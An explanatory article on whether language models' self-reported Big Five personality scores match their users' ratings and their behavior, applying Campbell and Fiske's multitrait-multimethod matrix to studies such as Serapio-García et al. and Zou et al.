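# Do language models' self-reported traits match their observed traits? Multitrait-multimethod evidence

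## How a trait is tested with several methods

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can fill in personality questionnaires. A researcher shows the model statements, asks how well each describes it on a scale from 1 to 5, and adds up the answers as one would for a person. The sum is a score on a trait, which is a lasting tendency, such as agreeableness or caution, on which respondents differ. These scores cost almost nothing to collect. To check whether a model that rates itself as cautious really is, a researcher can ask its users whether they find it cautious and observe whether it behaves cautiously on tasks that leave room for recklessness.

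Psychologists have long run the same check on people by measuring a trait with several methods, three of which are relevant here. In a self-report, the respondent answers questions about itself. For example, a model might rate how well "I avoid unnecessary risks" describes it. (For a language model, "self-report" refers only to the answers and does not imply an inner life.) An observer rating comes from a person or model that has seen the respondent's output. A user might rate a model's caution after an hour of conversation, or a second language model might rate it from the transcript. A behavioral measure records what the respondent does, such as how often a model in a gambling game bets its winnings again when it could keep them.

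Most of the traits in this literature belong to the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists use this set more than any other to describe human personality. Some score neuroticism in reverse, as emotional stability.

To compare two methods, researchers correlate their scores across respondents. A correlation near 1 means that respondents who score high by one method also score high by the other, while a correlation near 0 means that one score doesn't help predict the other. A correlation can't be computed from a single model, so the test needs many respondents that differ from one another. A correlation also doesn't detect a shift that all respondents share. If every model rated itself one point too high on caution, the correlation would stay the same.

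### The matrix and its four criteria

Suppose that self-rated caution and user-rated caution correlate at 0.40 across fifty models. The two methods could be agreeing about caution, or the correlation could come from something broader, such as some models sounding more polished and polish raising both scores. We can't tell which from this correlation alone. Campbell and Fiske (1959) raised this problem about psychological tests in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They thought a single correlation between methods meant little without others to compare it with, so they proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and putting all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

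A test score depends on both the trait being measured and the method used to measure it. In 1920, Edward Thorndike noticed that ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63, which seems too high to reflect the teachers themselves. The raters' general impression of each teacher had presumably influenced both ratings. Questionnaires have a similar problem called response bias, a tendency to answer toward one end of the scale whatever the item says. Score differences that come from the method rather than the trait are called method variance.

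One of Campbell and Fiske's data sets shows how to read the table. 124 first-year clinical psychology students rated themselves on 22 traits, and three teammates who had lived with each student for six days rated that student on the same traits. Here are three of the 22 traits.

| | Teammates: assertive | Teammates: cheerful | Teammates: serious | Self: assertive | Self: cheerful | Self: serious |
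|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teammates: assertive | (0.82) | | | | | |
| Teammates: cheerful | 0.37 | (0.76) | | | | |
| Teammates: serious | −0.15 | −0.19 | (0.70) | | | |
| Self: assertive | *0.46* | 0.36 | −0.15 | – | | |
| Self: cheerful | 0.09 | *0.24* | −0.25 | 0.23 | – | |
| Self: serious | −0.04 | −0.11 | *0.31* | −0.05 | −0.12 | – |

The figures in parentheses are reliabilities, the share of a score's variance that is reproducible and not random error; the paper gives none for the self-ratings. Below the reliabilities at top left stand the correlations between different traits as teammates rated them, and at bottom right the same correlations for the self-ratings. These are the different-trait, same-method correlations. The block at bottom left crosses the two methods. Its italic diagonal holds the same-trait, cross-method correlations, and the six figures around the diagonal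 are the different-trait, cross-method ones. (Many later papers keep Campbell and Fiske's heavier vocabulary, in which the diagonal holds "monotrait-heteromethod" values.)

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements for such a table. The first, convergent validity, is that the same-trait, cross-method correlations should differ from zero and be large enough to take seriously. The correlations of 0.46, 0.24 and 0.31 meet it, if modestly. The second is that each of these correlations should exceed the different-trait, cross-method correlations in its own row and column. Cheerfulness fails this requirement because teammates' ratings of students' cheerfulness correlate more strongly with the students' self-rated assertiveness (0.36) than with their self-rated cheerfulness (0.24). Campbell and Fiske thought the second requirement almost too obvious to state, but they found that published tests often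 failed to meet it.

A stricter requirement is that a trait's correlation with itself across methods should exceed its correlations with other traits measured by the same method. This is harder to meet because sharing a method raises only the second kind of correlation. Assertiveness passes, at 0.46 against 0.37 or less, and so does seriousness, but cheerfulness fails again. In the full set of 22 traits, many of them near-synonyms, none passed consistently. Finally, the traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the method, and in the table they do. Assertive and cheerful correlate most, assertive and serious less, and cheerful and serious least, both within each method and on both sides of the italic diagonal. For all 231 pairs of traits, the teammates' set of correlations matched the self-raters' set at 0.84. Every requirement after convergence concerns discriminant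 validity, the separation of measures meant to capture different traits.

Campbell and Fiske considered this about the best that personality ratings had to offer in 1959. More often they found tables like one from 1934, in which Kelley and Krey had measured courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive in schoolchildren using both classmates' ratings and a word-association test. The classmates' ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, close to the ratings' own reliabilities of 0.74 to 0.89. But classmates' ratings and test scores for the same trait correlated at 0.10 to 0.16. The children seem to have had one overall opinion of each classmate, although anyone who saw only their ratings would have found four reliably measured traits.

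When two methods fail to converge, the matrix does not show which one is wrong. Campbell and Fiske listed the possibilities: neither method measures the trait, only one does, or there is no single trait because the behavior depends on the situation each test creates. The last is plausible for language models. A model could be careful with medical questions and careless in a gambling game, in which case "caution" would name two unrelated habits. Unreliable scores also lower correlations, as does a sample whose members hardly differ, so both explanations need to be ruled out. Fifty models with similar training might vary so little in caution that two good methods would barely correlate.

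### Trait, method and error

A small piece of algebra makes the criteria look less arbitrary. Write any score as

score = aT + bM + error

where T is the respondent's standing on the trait and M is its standing on whatever the method adds, such as a readiness to agree with any statement at all. The weights a and b give the strength of each. Put all the scores, traits and methods on a standard scale with variance 1, assume that traits, methods and errors are uncorrelated, and use the same a and b for every measure. Then a² is the share of the variance that comes from the trait, b² is the share that comes from the method, and the remainder is random error.

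Two scores can correlate only through what they have in common, so each kind of entry in the matrix has a simple formula. The table shows the results for two invented cases. In the method-heavy case, a² is 0.10 and b² is 0.60; in the trait-heavy case, a² is 0.45 and b² is 0.25.

| Pair of scores | What they share | Correlation | Method-heavy case (invented) | Trait-heavy case (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
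| Same trait, different methods | T | a² | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Different traits, same method | M | b² | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Different traits, different methods | nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same trait, same method, measured twice (reliability) | T and M | a² + b² | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The reliabilities are identical, so a researcher who only ran each questionnaire a second time could not tell a measure that mostly captures the trait from one that mostly captures the method. In the method-heavy case, caution and agreeableness scores from the same questionnaire would correlate at 0.60, even though the two traits are unrelated by construction. A researcher could mistake that correlation for evidence that cautious models tend to be agreeable.

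In practice, traits correlate with each other, and so do methods. If traits correlate at ρ and methods at μ, the same-trait, cross-method correlation is a² + b²μ, and the different-trait, cross-method correlation is a²ρ + b²μ. Overlap between the methods raises both by b²μ, so the gap between them stays at a²(1 − ρ). For this reason Campbell and Fiske trusted the gap more than the size of the correlations on the diagonal, and said that evidence of relative validity may be all one can hope for in practice. In the method-heavy case, with μ at 0.5 and unrelated traits, self-rated and user-rated caution would correlate at 0.40, the respectable-looking figure from the start of the previous section. Self-rated caution and user-rated agreeableness would correlate at 0.30, so only 0.10 of the 0.40 comes from the trait.

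The algebra assumes that we already know which part is trait and which is method. Campbell and Fiske conceded that this depends on the tester's purpose. Someone studying the habit of agreeing with things will treat it as a trait, while everyone else treats it as contamination. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, go further by giving traits and methods equal standing. They also criticize the original procedure for comparing raw correlations, which still contain measurement error, and for offering no formal significance tests. Their version first estimates error-free correlations from several indicators of each trait, then tests the criteria on those. More complex statistical models split every score into trait and method factors, but the most complete of them often fails to reach a solution, even on data simulated to fit it. That is one reason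 researchers still read the matrix much as Campbell and Fiske did.

### Why a reliable score can still be wrong

Random error pulls correlations toward zero, so a low correlation between two methods might mean only that both are noisy. The standard correction for attenuation estimates what the correlation would be without the noise:

corrected r = r / √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

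With both reliabilities at 0.70, the square root of their product is also 0.70. Correction raises the method-heavy correlation from 0.10 to 0.14 and the trait-heavy one from 0.45 to 0.64. In the algebra above, the corrected correlation equals a² / (a² + b²), the trait's share of the reproducible variance. A longer questionnaire moves the observed correlation toward the same limit, because errors average out over many items but the method's effect, which is present in every item, does not. In the method-heavy case, noise therefore lowers the correlation only from 0.14 to 0.10.

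Campbell and Fiske placed reliability and validity on one continuum. Both are agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait, but the methods are as similar as possible for reliability and as different as possible for validity. Asking a model the same forty questions many times therefore tests only reliability.

A language model's ratings of people's traits can be highly repeatable but agree only weakly with the people's self-reports. In an early experiment, *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, up to 200 status updates from each of 1,000 Facebook users and asked for Big Five ratings three times. The repeated ratings agreed at 0.73 to 0.96, depending on the trait and the model, but they correlated at only 0.22 to 0.33 with the users' own answers to a 100-item questionnaire.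 The models' inconsistency explains little of this weak correlation. GPT-4's ratings of openness were the least repeatable, and correcting for that would raise their correlation with the questionnaire from 0.33 to 0.39 at most.

Peters and Matz also had ratings by Facebook friends for 68 of the users, and these correlated with the self-reports at 0.30 on average. A correlation of 0.3 is low compared with a reliability of 0.9, but it is ordinary for human observers, so it would be hasty to conclude from it that the models were poor judges.

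### How well the methods agree in people

*An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010) has the most complete figures on how well people's ratings of themselves agree with other people's ratings of them. Its meta-analyses cover 263 samples and more than 44,000 people. The table gives the paper's average correlations between a person's self-rating and one observer's rating, uncorrected for unreliability.

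| Trait | All observers | Spouse | Friend | Stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Emotional stability | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Openness | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Agreeableness | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.09 |

Even spouses' ratings correlate with people's self-ratings at only about 0.5. How much higher the "true" agreement is depends on what counts as error. When Connelly and Ones correct only for changes in a rater's answers from one occasion to the next, the correlations for all observers rise to between 0.39 and 0.51. When they also treat disagreement among observers as error, the correlations rise to between 0.71 and 0.82. This higher range estimates agreement with the average of an unlimited number of observers, and a single friend's ratings agree far less. Two observers of the same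 person correlate with each other at only 0.32 to 0.43, hardly better than an observer does with the person. If a single rater has a typical reliability of 0.30, ten raters are needed for their average to have a reliability above 0.80. A study that averages many ratings of each language model should therefore find higher agreement than one that uses a single rater, even if the models and questionnaires are the same.

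All of these correlations are calculated across people, one trait at a time. Some researchers instead correlate two sources' ratings of a single person across the whole profile of traits. Connelly and Ones left out these profile correlations because the two kinds of correlation measure different things.

Agreement with behavior tends to be weaker. In *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, Vazire and Mehl (2008) had 79 people wear a small recorder that switched on for 30 seconds every 12.5 minutes over four days. Assistants coded the recordings for 20 everyday behaviors, such as talking on the phone, laughing and watching television. The participants had already rated how much they did each of these compared with the average person, and friends and relatives had rated them too. Self-ratings and the pooled ratings of friends and relatives each correlated with the recorded behavior at 0.26 on average, and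 a single friend's ratings correlated at 0.23. The correlations varied widely by behavior. For watching television, the correlation for self-ratings was 0.55. For arguing, it was 0.28 for self-ratings and −0.05 for the others' ratings, while for attending class it was 0.07 for self-ratings and 0.33 for the others' ratings.

The raters judged exactly the behaviors that the recorder picked up, which is easier than predicting them from a broad trait such as extraversion, and this raises the correlations. But four days of half-minute snippets are a noisy measure of behavior, which lowers them. Correlations with coded behavior are higher in the laboratory studies that Vazire and Mehl review. One study found an average of 0.28 for self-reports and 0.44 for informants. Another, on behavior related to extraversion, found 0.39 for self-reports and 0.65 for strangers after a brief exposure. By these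 standards, a correlation of 0.3 between a language model's questionnaire score and its behavior in a task would be unremarkable, while 0.7 would be surprising enough to justify checking whether the two measures overlap.

Human studies also provide a benchmark for method variance. *Towards understanding assessments of the big five*, a multitrait-multimethod study from 2004, reports that self-reports of the Big Five were stable over three occasions but correlated moderately with one another. It also compared self-ratings with ratings by peers and parents. Ratings of the same trait converged across the three sources, while ratings of different traits were uncorrelated across sources. In the notation used above, ρ is close to zero and b² is not, so much of the correlation among the five traits in one person's answers comes from that person as the rater. Some correlation among Big Five scores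 from one questionnaire is therefore normal in humans, and correlation in a language model's answers is evidence of something specific to machines only if it is much larger.

### Which traits observers judge best

In 1995 the psychologist David Funder offered an explanation, which Connelly and Ones adopt, for the order of the traits in the table of self-other agreement. For a judgment to be accurate, the person must do something that bears on the trait, and the observer must be in a position to see it, notice it, and interpret it correctly. These steps are easier for some traits than for others. Extraversion is highly visible because it consists largely of what people do in company, while neuroticism and openness have more to do with feelings and thoughts, which others see only in part. Traits also differ in evaluativeness, meaning how much social approval depends on them. Agreeableness is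 strongly evaluative because most people would mind being thought unkind, while extraversion is only weakly so because few mind being thought quiet.

As one would expect, other people's ratings agree more closely with self-ratings when a trait is easier to see. Strangers' agreement with self-ratings is 0.22 for extraversion and 0.08 for emotional stability. For spouses, who hear about the person's worries, it is 0.50 for extraversion and 0.43 for emotional stability, so the gap is half as large.

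The effect of evaluativeness is more puzzling. When Connelly and Ones correct for differences among observers, agreement on agreeableness rises to 0.71, about level with emotional stability at 0.72 and not far below the other traits. This suggests that the lower uncorrected agreement is not due to people hiding their disagreeable side. Observers seem to see the evidence but interpret it differently, perhaps because their judgments of how likable someone is partly reflect how much they like that person.

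The level of agreement between self-ratings and ratings by others does not show which are more accurate when they differ. In *Who Knows What About a Person?*, Vazire (2010) proposed that the self should be the better judge of traits that are hard to observe, such as neuroticism, and that others should be the better judges of strongly evaluative traits. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, she described errors in how people rate their own intelligence and looks. Some people overrated themselves and others underrated themselves, so self-ratings had almost no relation to reality. Close friends often gave more flattering ratings than people gave themselves, but they still rated the smarter and better-looking people higher. The friends' flattery did not lower their accuracy as measured by correlation, because correlation ignores a shift shared by all the ratings.

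The human pattern suggests that language models' self-reports should match users' ratings more closely on some traits than on others. Talkativeness is easy to see in any transcript, so a mismatch between a model's self-report and its users' ratings would be good evidence against the questionnaire. A mismatch on neuroticism would be weaker evidence, since strangers' ratings of a person's neuroticism hardly agree with that person's own rating either.

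## Two questionnaires given to the same models

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) was the first influential multitrait-multimethod study of language models. The team, based mostly at Google DeepMind and Cambridge, gave each model two Big Five questionnaires and correlated the scores, so the second method was another questionnaire rather than observers or behavior. The study began with five Google models from the PaLM family, which dates from 2022. A revision in March 2025 raised the number to 18 by adding models that Meta and Mistral released in 2023 and three OpenAI models in versions from 2024. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work later in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models*. The newest model tested, a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, is now several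 generations old.

### Fifty biographies, 1,250 prompts

The main questionnaire, the IPIP-NEO, has 300 statements, such as "prefer variety to routine", with 60 for each trait. The other, the Big Five Inventory (BFI), has 44 short descriptions, such as "is talkative". Psychologists based the BFI on the everyday adjectives people use to describe one another, and the IPIP-NEO on existing theories of personality.

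Each prompt contained a single statement, so a model never saw its earlier answers. For the PaLM models, the researchers took whichever of the five possible answers the model rated most probable. For the other models, they used software that restricted the output to the permitted answers.

With this procedure, a model would give the same answer to the same prompt every time, leaving nothing to correlate, so the researchers varied the prompts. Each prompt told the model to answer as a person with a certain short biography. The 50 biographies were fictional and came from a public dataset; one begins "I like to garden. I like photography." The researchers combined every biography with five lead-in phrases ("Thinking about the statement," "Reflecting on the statement" and so on) and five wordings of the answer scale, making 50 × 5 × 5 = 1,250 profiles. The model answered both questionnaires under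 each profile, which gave one pair of scores per trait for each profile.

The respondents in each matrix are therefore 1,250 prompts given to one model. GPT-4o's matrix shows whether a gardener and a roofer rank in the same order on both questionnaires, but not whether GPT-4o is more agreeable than Llama 2.

The 1,250 profiles also use only 50 different biographies, each shared by 25 profiles. Serapio-García and colleagues considered this variation not random enough for conventional factor analysis, the usual way to check whether questionnaire items group into five traits. They describe the biographies as generic, but some come close to stating a trait level. One includes "I'm usually very shy", another "People notice how organized I am", and a third mentions depression, anxiety and not going out much. For such a profile, the two questionnaires will agree if the model bases its answers to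 both on that line.

### The correlations

For convergent validity, the researchers required a model's same-trait correlations between the two questionnaires to average at least 0.60. For discriminant validity, they required these correlations to exceed the different-trait correlations in the same row and column by at least 0.40 on average, ignoring signs. This second rule is Campbell and Fiske's second requirement with a fixed margin added. It omits their stricter comparison with correlations between different traits measured by the same questionnaire.

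In the table, the number before "B" is a model's size in billions of parameters. Base models are trained only to continue text, while instruction-tuned models are also trained to follow instructions. All the models below the first row are instruction-tuned.

| Model | Average gap | Same trait | Different traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six base models | −0.24 to 0.01 | −0.01 to 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.29 |
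| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B, longer training | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
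| GPT-4o mini | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.42 |

The base models failed completely, but most of their scores were too unreliable to correlate with anything, so we can learn little about traits from this failure. Within one family of instruction-tuned models, larger models did better. The smallest Flan-PaLM had a same-trait correlation above 0.80 for neuroticism but below 0.40 for openness.

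By these figures, seven models met the 0.40 rule: Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, Llama 2-Chat 70B, the three larger Flan-PaLM models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. Two of these are doubtful because a summary in the same preprint puts the gap at 0.39 for Llama 2-Chat 70B and 0.38 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-3.5 Turbo shows why Campbell and Fiske distrusted a single correlation. Its same-trait correlation is high, at 0.84, but its scores for different traits also correlate at 0.55.

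Even the models that pass have high different-trait correlations, at about 0.4. GPT-4o's figures fit two extreme explanations, if we score neuroticism as emotional stability so that the signs line up. Its same-trait correlation exceeds its different-trait correlation by 0.48. This gap equals a²(1 − ρ), where a² is the traits' contribution to the same-trait correlation and ρ is the correlation between traits. If the traits are unrelated across profiles, a² is 0.48, and the other 0.42 of the same-trait correlation comes from method effects the two questionnaires share. If the questionnaires share only the traits, a² is 0.90 and the traits correlate at 0.47.

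Other signs also suggest that the five traits are less distinct in models than in people. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave a newer version of the BFI to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, using 100 personas for each model. The items did not separate cleanly into the five groups found in human samples in any of the three models. Serapio-García and colleagues also ran a factor analysis, which they treated with caution given their own doubts. In Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, more than 72% of IPIP-NEO items grouped with the trait they are meant to measure. In Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, which had met the 0.40 rule, fewer than 45% did.

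### Why two questionnaires are nearly one method

Serapio-García and colleagues reason that strong correlations between the IPIP-NEO and the BFI mean that both are "capturing the same underlying signals" of each trait, because the two questionnaires differ in length and theoretical origin. They also gave the models 11 scales for things related to the Big Five in people, such as aggression, mood and creativity, and found many of the expected relations. In Flan-PaLM 540B, for example, conscientiousness correlated at 0.74 with the value placed on achievement. They count a trait as "validly synthesized" only when a model's answers pass every test of reliability and validity. Their claim covers only the personality that some models produce under particular prompts, which is narrower than the paper's title.

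The main objection is that the two instruments barely differ as methods. In both, a model rates statements about itself on a five-point scale after the same biography and lead-in phrase, and the researchers gave the five answer options parallel meanings across the questionnaires. Anything that affects all of a model's self-reports will therefore affect both scores, such as a readiness to agree, a preference for the flattering answer or skill at guessing what an item measures. Sühr and colleagues found that models often agree with both an item and its opposite. The correlation between methods, μ, is then close to 1, and the same-trait correlation is approximately a² + b², which is the formula for reliability. The 11 extra scales don't answer this objection, because they are also self-reports.

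A later paper, *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (2025), makes the same inference. It compared a personality questionnaire with a word-based analysis of the same simulated people and reported "robust convergence", though it added that one model had produced both sets of responses, which suggested internal consistency.

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that questionnaires can agree with one another but very little with other measures. Song and colleagues gave eight openly available models the BFI and its ten-item short form. To measure traits without self-description, they used 104 real requests for advice or conversation, each with five possible replies. In earlier research, 681 people had rated how closely the replies matched their own thinking, and these ratings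 linked some replies to particular traits. Song and colleagues calculated the probability each model assigned to each reply, and from this how strongly it favored replies linked to each trait.

They then ranked the five traits within each model. The rankings from the two questionnaires correlated at 0.77 on average, but the ranking from the model's replies correlated at only 0.26 with the full BFI and 0.11 with the short form. Results were similar for ten personal values, where the questionnaires correlated at 0.74 with each other and at about 0.3 with the replies. These correlations are calculated across the traits or values of a single model, so they can't be compared directly with the figures for GPT-4o or Flan-PaLM. Correlations over only five traits are also noisy, and those for single models ranged from −0.80 to 0.90.

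Song and colleagues blame the questionnaire items for making it obvious what they measure. Models could usually tell which trait or value an item was about, but they could almost never tell this for the replies. To test their explanation, the researchers rewrote the BFI with less obvious wording. For example, they replaced "Is talkative" with a description of someone who carries on a conversation after everyone else has run out of things to say. The trait an item belonged to explained 49% of the variation in a model's item scores on the original BFI and 24% on the rewritten version.

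But the problem may be with the replies. A model that favored one agreeable reply was no more likely to favor another, and trait labels explained the probabilities no better than random labels would. A measure whose items are unrelated to each other can't correlate strongly with anything else. Song and colleagues take this inconsistency as a sign that the models lack stable dispositions. It could also mean that the probability of a ready-made text depends mostly on its wording, though they did check that its length was not the cause. Either way, the 0.77 correlation between the questionnaires did not predict how the models ranked the replies.

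### Traits set by prompt and read from posts

Serapio-García and colleagues worried that their results could be an artifact of "common method bias", so they compared questionnaire scores with text that the models wrote. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025), Gregory Serapio-García said that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable in a questionnaire and then behave aggressively in tasks with the same prompts.

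For this they needed models with widely different trait levels, which they created by prompt. They assembled 104 adjectives for the low and high ends of the Big Five and added qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely" to get nine levels of each trait. A prompt for slightly low extraversion describes the character as a bit introverted, a bit silent, a bit timid and so on, alongside one of the 50 biographies. Five traits at nine levels with 50 biographies make 2,250 prompts. (Later researchers reused this method to build chatbots for people to rate and characters for other models to rate.)

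The questionnaire scores followed the instructions closely. In 11 of the 12 instruction-tuned models, the requested level and the IPIP-NEO score had an average rank correlation of at least 0.80. GPT-4o's median extraversion score rose from 1.02 at the lowest requested level to 4.90 at the highest, on a scale from 1 to 5.

Setting all five traits at once was harder than setting one. The gap between the median scores for "extremely low" and "extremely high", averaged over the traits, shrank from 3.5 points to 2.5 in GPT-4o and from 3.1 to 1.3 in Llama 2-Chat 70B. This weakens the case for discriminant validity, since a score that measured one trait alone should not depend so much on what the prompt says about the other four.

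The researchers then replaced the questionnaire with a request to write Facebook status updates as the person described. They used the largest model from each family: Flan-PaLM 540B, Llama 2-Chat 70B, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and GPT-4o. Flan-PaLM produced about 225,000 updates and the others up to 1.125 million each. When asked to write as someone with very low conscientiousness, Flan-PaLM wrote about waking from a four-hour nap and going off to play a video game. The researchers scored the text with Apply Magic Sauce, a program that predicts people's Big Five traits from their social media posts.

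Across the four models, the IPIP-NEO scores and the traits inferred from the posts correlated at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in an earlier study of people. The requested levels also correlated with the inferred traits, at 0.68 on average for Flan-PaLM and up to 0.82 for GPT-4o. The lowest correlation for any trait was 0.47, for openness in Flan-PaLM.

The posts are a real second method, and they rule out one version of the objection, that habits in using a rating scale explain the 0.67. The posts involve no rating scale, and a separate program scored them. But the questionnaire and the posts still share a prompt that describes the trait. If the prompt were the only link between two scores, their correlation should be roughly the product of each score's correlation with the prompt. For Flan-PaLM 540B, that product is 0.96 × 0.68, or 0.65. Serapio-García and colleagues reported a correlation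 of 0.55 for this model in 2023, so the prompt alone could account for it.

Copying from the prompt may have contributed to the correlations. The researchers hoped that the models would not simply repeat the prompt's adjectives, but two words from the adjective list, "depressed" and "nervous", were among the most common in Flan-PaLM's posts for extremely high neuroticism. The comparison with people is also uneven, because a range from "extremely low" to "extremely high" on every trait is far wider than the range in an ordinary sample of people, and a wider range raises correlations.

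The posts do show that a large model can carry a detailed character description from a questionnaire into its writing. Vaguer descriptions may not carry over. Song and colleagues told seven models to adopt a sex, an age group, a political leaning or a level of education, and compared the resulting shifts in values with differences between real groups in a European survey. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, the match averaged 0.60 for shifts in the 40-item values questionnaire and −0.03 for shifts in the probabilities of replies.

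Neither version of the study tests whether a default model, one without an assigned persona, writes in a way that matches its questionnaire answers. The design could hardly test this, because when Sühr and colleagues left out the personas, the answers varied too little to analyze, even with the models set to respond more randomly. A study of default models needs many different models as respondents.

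## Five hundred chatbots rated by their users

Serapio-García and colleagues used a program to infer traits from a model's posts, while Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM “Self-report”?*, used human raters. They built 500 chatbots with assigned personas, gave each one personality questionnaires, and had a different person talk with each chatbot and rate its personality. They posted the study in November 2024 and revised it in August 2025, after the Conference on Language Modeling accepted it. Every chatbot ran on GPT-4o, so this is an early result about how one model, now several generations old, plays assigned characters.

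### One trait and one user per chatbot

For each Big Five trait, the researchers drew ten random sets of five adjectives from the high end of Serapio-García and colleagues' list and ten from the low end. They put "extremely" before every adjective. This made 100 characters, one of them extremely kind, honest, trustful, unselfish and moral. Each prompt also included the trait and its level, but did not specify the other four traits.

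The 500 chatbots came from pairing each of the 100 characters with each of five tasks: interviewing the user for a job, helping with a crisis at work (the "public service" task), comforting the user, planning a trip, and explaining a difficult topic.

Each chatbot answered the 60-item BFI-2, which is a newer version of the Big Five Inventory, its 15-item extra-short form, the BFI-2-XS, and a 120-item version of the IPIP-NEO. The prompt contained the instruction to "respond in a way that matches this description", followed by one item, so the self-reports did not draw on any conversation. Users exchanged eight or nine turns with their chatbot on average, then rated it on the BFI-2-XS and filled in a second questionnaire about the experience. The self-reports cost about $37 to collect, and the human study cost about $1,092.

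The table's low and high columns give average scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, for the chatbots whose prompts set the trait to that level. The self-report figures average the three questionnaires. The correlations are across all 500 chatbots, including the 400 whose prompts did not set the trait in question.

| Trait | Self-report, low | Self-report, high | Users, low | Users, high | Self-user correlation |
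|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 1.22 | 4.86 | 3.27 | 4.00 | 0.20 |
| Agreeableness | 1.50 | 4.87 | 1.69 | 4.11 | 0.58 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.14 | 4.82 | 3.54 | 4.15 | 0.25 |
| Neuroticism | 1.06 | 4.87 | 1.79 | 2.76 | 0.33 |
| Openness | 1.33 | 4.88 | 3.27 | 3.75 | 0.23 |

The questionnaire scores spanned almost the whole scale. Users' ratings differed in the intended direction on every trait, but by one point or less except on agreeableness. Users rated even the chatbots prompted to be "extremely" neurotic as fairly calm. Zou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may suppress anxious traits while it works on a task, even when the prompt asks for them. The choice of questionnaire made little difference. For each trait, the three questionnaires' correlations with users' ratings were within 0.07 of each other.

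The five correlations between chatbots' self-reports and users' ratings average 0.32, close to the average of 0.35 that Connelly and Ones found between people's self-ratings and observers' ratings. They are also well above the 0.13 found when the observers are strangers, the closest human equivalent of users who have chatted with a bot for ten minutes. Zou and colleagues still conclude that self-reports align poorly with what users perceive. More surprisingly, chatbots' self-reports agree with users' ratings most on agreeableness and least on extraversion, the reverse of the pattern in people.

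Agreeableness may be different because GPT-4o is friendly unless told otherwise. Users' ratings of agreeableness averaged 3.80 across all 500 chatbots, which implies about 4.0 for the 400 whose prompts didn't specify the trait. The chatbots told to be extremely agreeable averaged only slightly more, at 4.11, while those told to be disagreeable averaged 1.69, so almost all of the effect came from the prompts to be disagreeable. By the same calculation, a high setting raised users' ratings by about 0.8 points for neuroticism and 0.5 for openness, but by only 0.3 for extraversion and 0.1 for conscientiousness. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026), in which language models did the rating, similarly reports that asking for a trait had a clear effect on openness and neuroticism and a weaker one on conscientiousness and agreeableness.

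Low extraversion seems hard to express in a chat, where a chatbot has to answer every message and has few ways to be quiet. Users still rated the chatbots set to be extremely introverted at 3.27 for extraversion, above the middle of the scale. Völkel, Schoedel and colleagues (2022) had the same problem earlier, in *User Perceptions of Extraversion in Chatbots after Repeated Use*. Their 34 users recognized an extraverted and an average chatbot, but wording alone was not enough to make a third seem introverted.

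### The matrix with users in it

The next table combines users' ratings and BFI-2-XS self-reports, which use the same 15 items. Correlations between different traits are above the diagonal for users' ratings and below it for self-reports. The italic diagonal shows the correlation between self-reports and users' ratings for each trait.

| | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism | Openness |
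|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | *0.23* | 0.18 | 0.37 | −0.21 | 0.28 |
| Agreeableness | 0.34 | *0.59* | 0.56 | −0.39 | 0.57 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.56 | 0.56 | *0.24* | −0.56 | 0.50 |
| Neuroticism | −0.57 | −0.49 | −0.72 | *0.29* | −0.29 |
| Openness | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.49 | −0.36 | *0.24* |

The questionnaires do well when compared only with each other, not with the users' ratings. Correlations between questionnaires for the same trait range from 0.81 to 0.91, with averages of 0.85 to 0.88. Even the lowest is above the strongest correlation between two traits within one questionnaire, which has an absolute value of 0.80. The questionnaires therefore meet Campbell and Fiske's convergence requirement and pass their strict comparison with other traits measured by the same method.

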